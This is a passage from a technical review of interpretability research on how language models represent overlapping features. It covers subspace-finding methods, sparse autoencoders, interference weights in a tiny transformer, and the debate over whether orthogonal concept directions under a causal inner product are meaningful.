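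The training objective has no term for groups, so the separation came from the data. It weakened when the groups were rarely active together. With each group silent 75% of the time, both were active on only about 6% of inputs, and small overlaps appeared between them. The number of available dimensions mattered too. Huang and Hahn also tried four groups, two with 5 features and two with 15. In 10 dimensions, the two large groups, whose individual features were rarer, shared dimensions.

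### Finding the subspaces without labels

Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Huang and Hahn developed neighbour distance minimisation to look for such subspaces using only the model's activations.

Picture a space with three exclusive features in the horizontal plane and two more along the vertical axis. Each activation is a sum of one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations lie on just three lines, so each has a close neighbour. Split the space the wrong way, say into a vertical plane and the remaining horizontal axis, and the projections spread out over the whole vertical plane, where neighbours are further apart. The right split is the one that brings neighbours closest together. For GPT-2 small, the procedure goes like this:

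1. Multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any lengths or angles. Cut the new coordinates into blocks of 32.
2. For each activation and each block, search a large pool of other activations for the nearest neighbour, comparing only the coordinates in that block.
3. Adjust the matrix to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, keeping it orthogonal, and repeat with fresh activations.
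4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by the number of dimensions in the two blocks combined, and merge the pairs that score highest above a threshold.
5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

A second justification doesn't depend on features forming neat groups. Small distances between neighbouring activations in a block mean that the block has low entropy, which is roughly how spread out its activations are. Rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the individual blocks makes them less dependent on one another.

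On the toy model with 40 features, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, with six dimensions for each. With 160 or 400 features, it came close but left some blocks mixed.

Huang and Hahn tested it on GPT-2 small using two tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had worked out. One was the names task with John and Mary. In the other, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a number above 32. Each of five tests targeted one piece of information, such as the starting year or the position of a name, at a particular layer. Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at a time from a prompt in which that information was different, and measured how much the output changed.

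If a piece of information has its own subspace, patching that subspace should have a large effect and patching the others should have almost none. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the effects are distributed. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all of it. Each test has three scores, one for the raw effects and two that correct for the size and the variance of the subspaces.

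| How the subspaces were chosen | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two orderings) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation using a few directions from a long list. In the test with the starting year, patching the best subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, while patching the second-best lowered it by 5.

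The gap to the random rotation is large and convincing. The 0.71 is a little inflated, because it is the best of 24 settings scored on these same tests, and the worst setting scored 0.52. The 0.56 is likewise the best of 13 settings.

Another limitation is that the method can only produce perpendicular blocks, because it divides up the coordinates of a rotated space. The result shows that a perpendicular split can concentrate the causal effect of one piece of information in one block, but not whether a split at other angles would fit the model better.

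Huang and Hahn also interpreted many of the blocks by looking at which texts produced similar activations. After the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, one block holds the previous token, another the position in the text, and another the general topic. Two of the eleven blocks had no clear interpretation.

They also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on prompts that contradict what it has memorised, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Normally the model repeated the false claim about 60% of the time. When they patched a single block of 256 dimensions with activations from prompts about an invented person, about whom the model had memorised nothing, it repeated the claim every time. They also tried to disrupt the copying of the claim by patching the same block, but this had no effect. Patching another block, of 64 dimensions, affected only the copying.

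### What this suggests for language and style

None of these experiments involved a choice of output language or style, so what follows is inference.

Target languages are close to the ideal group to pack into a small subspace separate from other features. A model writes nearly every sentence in a single language, so the features for French and German can overlap with little interference. Almost any meaning can be expressed in any language, so overlap between languages and meanings would cause interference in ordinary use. The target language also affects nearly every token the model predicts, and in the toy models, frequent and important features get more space.

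The prediction of separate directions is weaker for the target language and the *input* language. The two languages are usually the same, so the features "the text is in French" and "write in French" are almost always active together. In the toy models, features that occur together may get perpendicular directions, lie close together or merge, depending on how much room the model has.

Style fits the argument less well. Formal and casual exclude each other, but a text can be formal, brief and friendly at once. Style is better treated as several small groups of features, which would have to keep apart from one another as well as from meaning. Style also correlates with topic, as Popp and colleagues showed with their classifier. For example, contracts are formal and recipes are brief.

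It is unclear how far the argument applies to real models. The toy model has to recover every feature, whereas a language model needs only the ones that help it predict text, and it also has to compute with them. That computation brings interference between weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this interference a central issue for explaining how a model works in general, not just on one example.

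### When overlap helps

The interference described so far is noise that a model tolerates or filters out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can also be useful. They trained the same kind of toy model on real text from Wikipedia articles. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in those articles, excluding very common ones such as "the". Each input records which of these words occur in a passage, and the model has to compress that record and then recover it.

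Words in real text are far from independent. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", and the trained model gave these two words overlapping directions. When both occur, the interference term from "December" is positive, so it adds to the readout for "Christmas" and makes it more accurate.

"Beatles" was too rare in these articles to get much space of its own. When Prieto and colleagues fed the model that word alone, it recovered almost nothing. In real passages, which also contain related words such as the band members' surnames, the model explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present. The surrounding words improved its recovery in 81% of the passages that contained it. In passages about the band that don't contain the word, a negative bias and the ReLU keep the readout low, so the model used both mechanisms for the same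 word.

The same pressure arranges the feature directions for the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. It also groups the directions for words with related meanings into clusters. Both patterns also occur in real language models. The standard account, in which directions spread out to limit overlap, doesn't explain them.

This kind of overlap appeared mainly when space was tight or when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does. Filtering out interference takes a vector of about length one for every feature, so for 10,000 words the squared weights add up to roughly 10,000. A solution that relies on correlations can reduce that total to the number of dimensions, for instance 1,000. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions moved apart again, first for the months and then for the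 Roman numerals. Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as intentionally simple and don't have a full account of when each mechanism dominates.

This is compatible with Huang and Hahn, even though their toy model gave perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. In their data, knowing which feature is active in one group doesn't help predict which is active in the other, so any overlap between the groups only adds noise. "December", by contrast, does help predict "Christmas". Groups that are often active together should therefore have perpendicular directions if their features don't predict each other, while features that do may benefit from overlapping when dimensions are scarce.

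Meaning and target language look more like the first case, although French text is surely more often about France. Style and topic look more like the second. Suppose the directions for "formal" and "legal" have an inner product of 0.3. In a contract where both have strength 3, each readout gains 0.9 from the other feature, which makes both easier for later layers to detect. But if someone adds 5 units of formality to a casual recipe, the readout for "legal" rises by 1.5, although the recipe has nothing to do with law. An overlap that helps the model process ordinary text can therefore make it harder to change the style without changing the meaning.

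## How is interference measured in a trained transformer?

The true features of a trained transformer are unknown, so researchers must first estimate them from the model's activations. How accurately they can then measure interference depends on how good that estimate is.

### Estimating the features

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation x, computes a long list z of feature strengths, sets nearly all of them to zero and rebuilds x from the rest:

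z = TopK(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the estimated direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to bring x̂ close to x.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each of its features therefore reads along one direction and writes along another. The features can replace the MLP's neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and one can then compute the virtual weight between two features just as between two neurons.

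The features an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, cite work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An autoencoder can also split one feature of the model into several. If it finds three near-copies of "the text is in French", they will overlap strongly, and a measure of overlap will count this duplication as interference.

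### Overlap between directions

The simplest measure of interference uses only the feature directions. If these are the columns of a matrix W, the Gram matrix WᵀW contains all their inner products, with ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. Rotating the whole space leaves this matrix unchanged, so it doesn't depend on how the features line up with individual neurons. A neuron can respond to two features even if their directions are at right angles.

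The capacity of a feature condenses its row of the Gram matrix into one number:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and its capacity falls towards zero as the feature overlaps with more of them. The language and style directions, with an inner product of 0.2, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96. In the pentagon, where five features share a plane, each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so one can think of a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself.

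Neither the Gram matrix nor the capacity depends on which features are active together, so the features for French and German could have low capacities and still hardly ever interfere with each other if they are rarely active together.

### Readout error

A stronger measure compares the readout of a feature with its actual strength. Suppose that a later layer reads feature i along a direction vᵢ, and that r is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. Shi and colleagues split the readout into three terms:

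⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩fᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ + ⟨vᵢ, r⟩

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are feature strengths, and the sum runs over all features other than i. The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference described in the previous section. The third term involves r, which the toy models don't have. In a trained model, r can be large because autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly.

Interference in a trained transformer depends on the overlap between the directions the model reads along and those it writes along. In the language and style example, reading along the corrected direction w reduces the interference to zero, even though the Gram matrix entry stays at 0.2.

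Measured interference also depends on the texts used, because they determine how much the features vary and whether they are correlated. If the features vary independently around zero, feature j adds ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩² times its variance to the average squared error in the readout of feature i. An overlap of 0.2 with a feature of variance 9 therefore adds 0.36, while the same overlap with a feature of variance 0.01 adds only 0.0004. Correlated features add further terms, which can be negative, so the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" could improve both readouts.

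Computing this error requires the true strengths. Experimenters can label texts for a property such as "the text is in French", but for most autoencoder features they have no labels, only the autoencoder's own estimate of the strength.

A low readout error shows only that the feature can be read accurately. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, and this claim is at the second level, just above the claim that the activation carries some information about the feature. Higher levels include the claim that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The top level is the claim that an account of the mechanism predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. Claims at these higher levels require experiments that change something in the model.

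### Does editing one feature disturb the others?

Miller and colleagues trained features to overlap less and checked whether editing one of them then had fewer side effects. They started from an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features for a stream of 2,304 dimensions, and trained it further with a penalty on overlap. For each activation, the loss was

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ ⟨fⱼ, fₖ⟩²

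where fⱼ and fₖ are now feature directions and the sum runs over pairs of different features. (To save computation, each training step used only the pairs among 1,024 randomly drawn features.) The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared four versions, with λ at 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

Next they inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26, so everything in the stream had to pass through 20 active features per token. They froze the feature directions and fine-tuned the rest of the system on maths problems. The four versions did about equally well on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems.

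The lower bound in the previous section means that 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.0205. Random directions have 0.0208, so a penalty on overlap can't do noticeably better than random directions on average. It can only remove the extra overlap that learned features have. The learned features did have extra overlap, since the version without a penalty had the most and each stricter penalty reduced it further.

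The edits used 12 features that stand for men's first names and 30 math problems about a man. Each edit switched off the feature for the name in the problem whenever it became active, and switched on the feature for another name. Testing every ordered pair of names on the 30 problems gave 3,960 edited problems. An isolated edit should change the name in the answer without changing the arithmetic. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers under the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

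They also tried replacing "Mike" with a feature for aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still calculated that he writes 624 pages of letters a year. The model evidently adapted the inserted concept to a context that required a person.

Two further measures cover the side effects. The first is the share of tokens in the normal answer that also appear, in the same order, in the edited answer, where higher is better. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features used in the two answers, where lower is better and the value is zero if each feature is used equally often in both. Miller and colleagues ran the same test with animals and locations in place of names.

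| Concept edited | Wording kept, no penalty | Wording kept, strictest penalty | Change in features, no penalty | Change in features, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 0.763 | 0.773 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Animals | 0.761 | 0.819 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| Locations | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.236 | 0.182 |

Judging by the confidence intervals, the wording clearly improved only for animals. The change in features clearly shrank for locations and, by a small amount, for names. The side effects also did not shrink steadily as the penalty grew. For names, the two weaker penalties made both measures worse than no penalty.

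The better control over names is more convincing because it grew with the penalty and also appeared in a second model, Llama 3.2 1B. But the angles may not be the only cause. Under the strictest penalty, the Gemma autoencoder used only about two thirds as many features as the version without a penalty, so each edit had fewer other features to disturb. The task was also fairly easy in one respect because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem. A correct answer after the edit is therefore weak evidence about features that do take part in the calculation.

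They also prove a bound that links overlap to the effect of an edit. Suppose that K of the n features are active at a time, with variance σ², and that someone changes one feature by δ. Averaged over features, the squared error in the output probabilities is then at most

constant × (n − 1) × μ × (Kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the average squared overlap between two features. Larger edits and larger overlaps both allow more error. The proof assumes, however, that the model reads every feature along the direction on which it is written. A layer that reads along a corrected direction, such as w, could do much better. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect that less overlap helps, but it can't tell us how much interference a real model suffers.

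### Connections that are never used

The difficulty would remain even if we knew the features perfectly, because unrelated features in a crowded residual stream usually have some virtual weight between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines an interference weight as a direct connection of this kind that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

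Olah and colleagues also considered a second definition of interference, as the difference between the weight a model has and the weight it would have if it had room for every connection. This is harder to apply because finding the ideal weights would require training the expanded model. They found a possible way to recognise interference by training two copies of a toy model from different random seeds, each representing 100 features in 20 dimensions. The same weights were useful in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated.

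In larger models, researchers have mostly relied on coactivation, meaning which features are active together. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such weights presumably do nothing. In an 18-layer research model, even a significant proportion of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

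Expected residual attribution, or ERA, scales each virtual weight by how often and how strongly it comes into play. Let V be the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and let aᵢ and aⱼ be their strengths. With E for the average over all tokens,

ERA = V × E[aᵢ, counted as 0 wherever feature j is inactive]

A target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target feature is strong:

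TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Suppose a feature for French text has a virtual weight of 5 to a feature for baseball scores and 0.5 to a feature for French verb endings. If the French text and baseball features are never active together, the ERA and TWERA between them are both zero despite the large weight. If the French text and verb-ending features are active on the same 1% of tokens, each with strength 1, the ERA between them is 0.005 and the TWERA is 0.5.

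Both scores can miss suppression. If a strong negative weight keeps its target feature inactive whenever the source feature is active, the two features are never active together, and the connection scores zero despite its strong effect.

TWERA still helps somewhat to predict what an edit will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to mean "green" and are both active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the second has no effect, because its strongest connections by TWERA are mainly to features for colour codes in web pages. Suppressing the second feature does change the answer when the question is about the code for green.

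To test whether this generalises, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.446 when it saw example texts and the output tokens each feature promotes directly. Adding the connections ranked by TWERA improved the score to 0.355, a modest gain on ten small groups that is still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

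### A model small enough to test the connections

Whether a connection is harmful depends on its effect on the model's predictions, which coactivation doesn't measure. Turner and colleagues therefore built a transformer small enough to measure this effect directly. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every direct path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's errors so that the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original.

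The expanded model has a separate weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that pass through an attention head or determine where a head attends. It has about 331 million of these virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of learned parameters. Any structure in the virtual weights has to come from those parameters.

They measured two things about each weight. The first, effectiveness, is how much the weight changes the model's predictions. Let a be the list of changes that the weight makes to the output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and p the list of the model's probabilities. Then

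effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Varₚ(a) is the variance of the score changes, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If all scores rise by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because the probabilities don't change. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

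For a weight w that affects the score of a single token, this becomes

½ w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the strength of the source and p is now the probability of that one token. Take a weight of 2 whose source is active, with strength 1, on one token in a thousand. If the target then has a probability of 0.1, the effectiveness is 0.00018 nats (the unit of the model's loss). If the target has a probability of 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 900 times smaller, although the weight is the same. A large weight can thus be nearly powerless because other parts of the model always outvote it.

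Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when one removes the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For a weight to a single output token, the change at each position is

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw if that token comes next

and only the first term if it doesn't. In the example with w = 2, s = 1 and p = 0.1, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 when the target is wrong and raises it by 1.91 when the target is right. The weight is therefore worth having if the target is right more than about 4.5% of the time.

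### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", the beginning of a neurotransmitter's name, with "E". The last token it has read is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. So only the first term of the helpfulness formula applies, and that term is always negative for a positive weight, which means this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

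The damage is small because this weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". The connections from "IN" with the highest effectiveness all lead to plausible endings in capital letters, with "T" first and "E" second.

This is the clearest evidence so far that interference weights exist in a trained transformer. It doesn't depend on the quality of a transcoder, because the connection runs from one known token to another. If training could set each virtual weight separately, there would be no reason for this one to be large.

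A feature's largest weights can be helpful or misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which promote the East Asian full stop and the opening bytes of Chinese characters, are among its helpful ones. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, which are useless or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights stay near the top. Someone who labelled this feature by the tokens it promotes most strongly could get the language wrong. The training text consisted of documents labelled as English or code, so it probably contained little text in other languages, and a multilingual model may do better.

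Weights that suppress a feature also matter. For a feature that detects line breaks in computer code, the most effective weights are negative ones from tokens such as spaces. Attention provides the information that the current token is in a block of code, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive unless that token is a line break. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but a second path, through attention, almost exactly cancels them. Looking at the direct weights alone would therefore suggest that the feature detects position. Turner and colleagues could detect the suppression because they recomputed whether the feature would be active without each weight. ERA would assign no credit to a weight that keeps the feature inactive.

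### How much of the model is interference?

Most virtual weights have little effect on the model's loss. When Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70%, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more, as one would expect if size is a poor guide to function.

To distinguish weights that do harm from those that do nothing, they also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, using a billion tokens of text. About 48% helped on average, 13% had no effect, and roughly 39% were harmful on average, many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit across the sample was about 13 times the total harm.

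In a second sample, which included more of the extremes, the most effective weights in every family were helpful, and they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. This is to be expected, because training puts strong pressure on a connection that often spoils the prediction and little on one that is nearly always outweighed by others. It suggests that harmful interference survives mainly where it does little harm to predictions, at least on text like the training data. An edit such as adding a large language vector can take the model outside the conditions found on such text. Connections that normally have no effect may then have one, and there was no pressure during training to make them harmless.

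The model is still complex after interference is removed. If 48% of its 331 million weights help at least a little, about 158 million remain to be explained, though the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. Most of the benefit comes from far fewer weights, with about 2.4% providing 90% of the total and 13.6% providing 99%. But these figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once can have a different effect. When pruned to 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, the model performed much worse.

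These methods will be hard to apply to large models. Olah and colleagues mention transcoders with tens of millions of features and fear that billions may be necessary. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, and it takes a lot of text to tell whether a single weight helps, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Even for the tiny model, Turner and colleagues could measure how helpful the weights were for only a sample of them. Larger models also have many layers and normalise the stream, so a connection can affect the output through a long series of nonlinear steps. The proportions of helpful and harmful weights could be quite different in these models.

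Turner and colleagues think that better scores for individual weights won't make the model much sparser, and that the main obstacle is the choice of units. The same computation can require millions of weights in one set of units and only a few in another. They suggest that the model might organise its tokens by language or part of speech, in which case thousands of weights from French tokens to French tokens could all come from a single rule about French.

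### From single features to kinds of information

As described, each of these measures assigns a number to a feature, a pair of features or an edit. None measures how much one kind of information, such as target language, interferes with another, such as style. Most could be extended to do so. In the Gram matrix, the block with language directions as rows and style directions as columns contains every overlap between the two groups. One could also add up the effectiveness of all connections from language features to style features.

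Miller and colleagues test for side effects by counting how much of the original wording survives an edit, which works when only a name should change. If an edit switches the answer from English to French, almost none of the wording should survive, so a perfect edit would score close to zero. To extend the test to such edits, experimenters would have to score the answer's language, meaning and style separately. They would also have to edit each of the three in turn, since changing the language might disturb the style more than the reverse.

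A theory by Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, does treat interference in groups, though the groups are the features of a fine-tuning task and those behind a model's general abilities. If N equally important features are all active with strength 1, the cost of their interference is proportional to

Σₙ (Σⱼ ⟨fₙ, fⱼ⟩)²

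where the inner sum leaves out feature n itself. Small overlaps with the same sign add up. With ten features and an overlap of 0.1 between every two, each readout is 1.9 where it should be 1.

When fine-tuning texts repeatedly activate the same features together, the model has to reduce the interference between them. Chen and colleagues argue that if space is short, it will merge the features, as the toy models did, which also frees up room for others. Merging loses almost no information on the fine-tuning texts, but on other texts, where only one of the features is present, the model can no longer distinguish between them. If it has merged two perpendicular features, it will represent either one as half of each. The argument relies on an idealised model in which every feature has its own row of weights. If it applies to language and style, fine-tuning a model only on formal French could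 merge the features for French and formality, so that a later request for casual French would still produce somewhat formal text.

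## What does a right angle between two directions prove?

Whether two directions are at right angles can depend on the coordinates we use to describe the model. We can change the coordinates so that the angle becomes acute while every output stays the same. Anyone who says that language and style are "orthogonal" therefore needs a reason for measuring the angle in the coordinates they chose. They also need to compare it with the angles between random directions, because almost any two directions in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular.

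### The angle depends on the coordinates

Let λ be the final, normalised stream vector and γ(y) the output vector of token y, its row of the unembedding matrix. The token's score is the inner product of the two. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that for any invertible matrix A, one can replace

γ by Aγ and λ by A⁻ᵀλ

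without changing a single score. (A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.) Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version over another.

Suppose that in a two-dimensional model the step from "king" to "roi" is (1, 0) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 1), an angle of 45 degrees. If the stream vector is (2, 3), "roi" scores 2 points more than "king", and "queen" scores 5 more. If we replace every output vector (a, b) by (a − b, b) and every stream vector (a, b) by (a, a + b), the two steps become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at a right angle. The stream vector becomes (2, 5), so "roi" and "queen" still score 2 and 5 points more than "king".

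Earlier in the stream, the space can be stretched less freely, because stretching would change the length by which the normalisation step divides. But that division rescales all readouts together, so it is a weak reason to think that perpendicular directions carry unrelated information.

Changing coordinates multiplies vectors added to the stream by a matrix A and output vectors by A⁻ᵀ. These cancel in the inner product of an added vector with an output vector, so the inner product of a writing direction with a reading direction is the same in any coordinates. The cosine between two steering vectors can change, because both are multiplied by A.

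### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose their inner product so that "causally separable" concepts, those that can vary independently, are orthogonal. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be made French and Russian at once.

To find a suitable inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the readouts of two separable concepts are independent. Learning that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (This concerns the list of words. In actual text, French passages might well be mostly about men.) The assumption narrows the choice without settling it, and from the remaining options they take the simplest:

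⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together across the vocabulary. This formula is equivalent to *whitening* the space (rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction) and then taking the ordinary inner product.

Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 9 across the vocabulary, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Let the step to French be (3, 1) and the step to female be (3, −1). Their ordinary inner product is 9 − 1 = 8, which gives a cosine of 0.8 and an angle of 37 degrees. Their causal inner product divides each term by the coordinate's variance, which gives 9/9 − 1/1 = 0. The first coordinate gets less weight because many pairs of words differ in it by as much as these steps do.

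The formula also produces a steering vector. Multiplying the French step by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives (1/3, 1), which has an inner product of 2 with the French step and 0 with the female step. Adding it to the stream favours French words over English ones but doesn't favour "queen" over "king".

### The test on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 4,096 dimensions. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from a standard collection of word analogies, four were language pairs and one contrasted common words with rare ones. For each concept, they averaged the differences between matched words, using 46 pairs for English-to-French, such as "April" and "avril", and 11 for male-to-female.

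Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and many of the exceptions made sense. Capitalisation, for instance, overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns while French and Spanish have similar rules. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well on Llama 2, although the common-to-rare direction overlapped with many unrelated concepts. On Gemma 2B it failed to reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product still worked.

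They also added steering vectors to the final stream vector on 15 prompts that the model continues with "king", such as "Long live the". The male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" about the same. The French-to-Spanish vector changed neither.

This experiment is less independent of the first result than it looks, because it checks the same geometry on particular words. Adding a vector s at this point changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly sᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the prompt. With their choice of s, this change is again a causal inner product. The experiment also shows that a right angle does guarantee independence at the end of the model, where no later layer can mix the two concepts.

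### The triviality objection

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". Each category gets its own vector. The theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", so that making a text more about animals doesn't make it more about mammals in particular. It also predicts that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a simplex, a family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. Tests on Gemma 2B seemed to confirm both predictions.

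Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reply that the same results appear where they shouldn't. They ran the original code on three new cases:

- They sorted emotion words into groups such as joy and sadness. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative values.
- They made up five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. One contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories showed the same right angles and formed simplices too.
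- They replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, and the pattern was still there.

Their proof starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening then makes every token's vector perpendicular to every other, whether or not anyone has trained the model. Take six tokens, a to f, and call the first three "bleggs". Call a alone a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then

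blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The inner product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two directions are at a right angle, as predicted, even though the categories mean nothing. They are perpendicular because every lant is a blegg.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions (about 256,000 and 2,048 in Gemma 2B), so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But it does minimize their total squared overlap for a given total squared length, again regardless of training. By the 1/√d rule, the inner product of two unrelated directions is then typically about 0.022. The simplices are also unsurprising, since four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron.

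Joy and sadness are the weakest of the three examples because they aren't opposites in every respect, since a text about feelings makes both words more likely. The nonsense categories and the random vectors are much harder to explain away.

### The reply

Park and colleagues added controls to a later version of their paper, which uses 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. First they replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine moved far from zero, as it would for any two unrelated vectors p and c of equal length, because the cosine between p and c − p is then −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the original result.

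They then shuffled the output vectors among the words, which destroys the meaning of every category but keeps all mammals among the animals. The right angles remained, which confirms, as in the blegg example, that including one category in another is enough to produce them.

In the last control, they estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so some of the words used for "mammal" were not used for "animal". With shuffled vectors, the cosine fell to around −0.2. This is close to the −0.24 expected by chance if category vectors are simple averages of random vectors and the parent has twice as many words as the child. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed close to zero. Two different samples of animal words evidently have nearly the same average, because animal words share a component.

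Other results support the same conclusion. Words left out when estimating a category's vector still had projections onto it close to 1, as expected, compared with close to 0 for shuffled vectors. Related categories such as "mammal" and "bird" had similar vectors, but shuffling made them nearly perpendicular.

The reply shows that the trained vectors contain real semantic structure. However, its most convincing evidence is of overlap, where held-out animal words share a direction with other animal words, and related categories share one too. A near-zero cosine between two unrelated concepts remains weak evidence, because two unrelated word lists would usually give the same result. The right angle between English-to-French and male-to-female in Llama 2 is an example.

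Individual word pairs can also shift a lot even when the average barely changes. When Park and colleagues added the plant-to-animal vector, the log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by an average of 5.1, while those of reptile words over mammal words fell by an average of only 0.06. But the standard deviation across the mammal–reptile pairs was 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair changed by a factor of about three, up or down.

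All of this applies only to the final layer. Park and colleagues say their whitening technique doesn't work for internal layers and that the right geometry there is an open question. Researchers usually add steering vectors for language and style to internal layers.

### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

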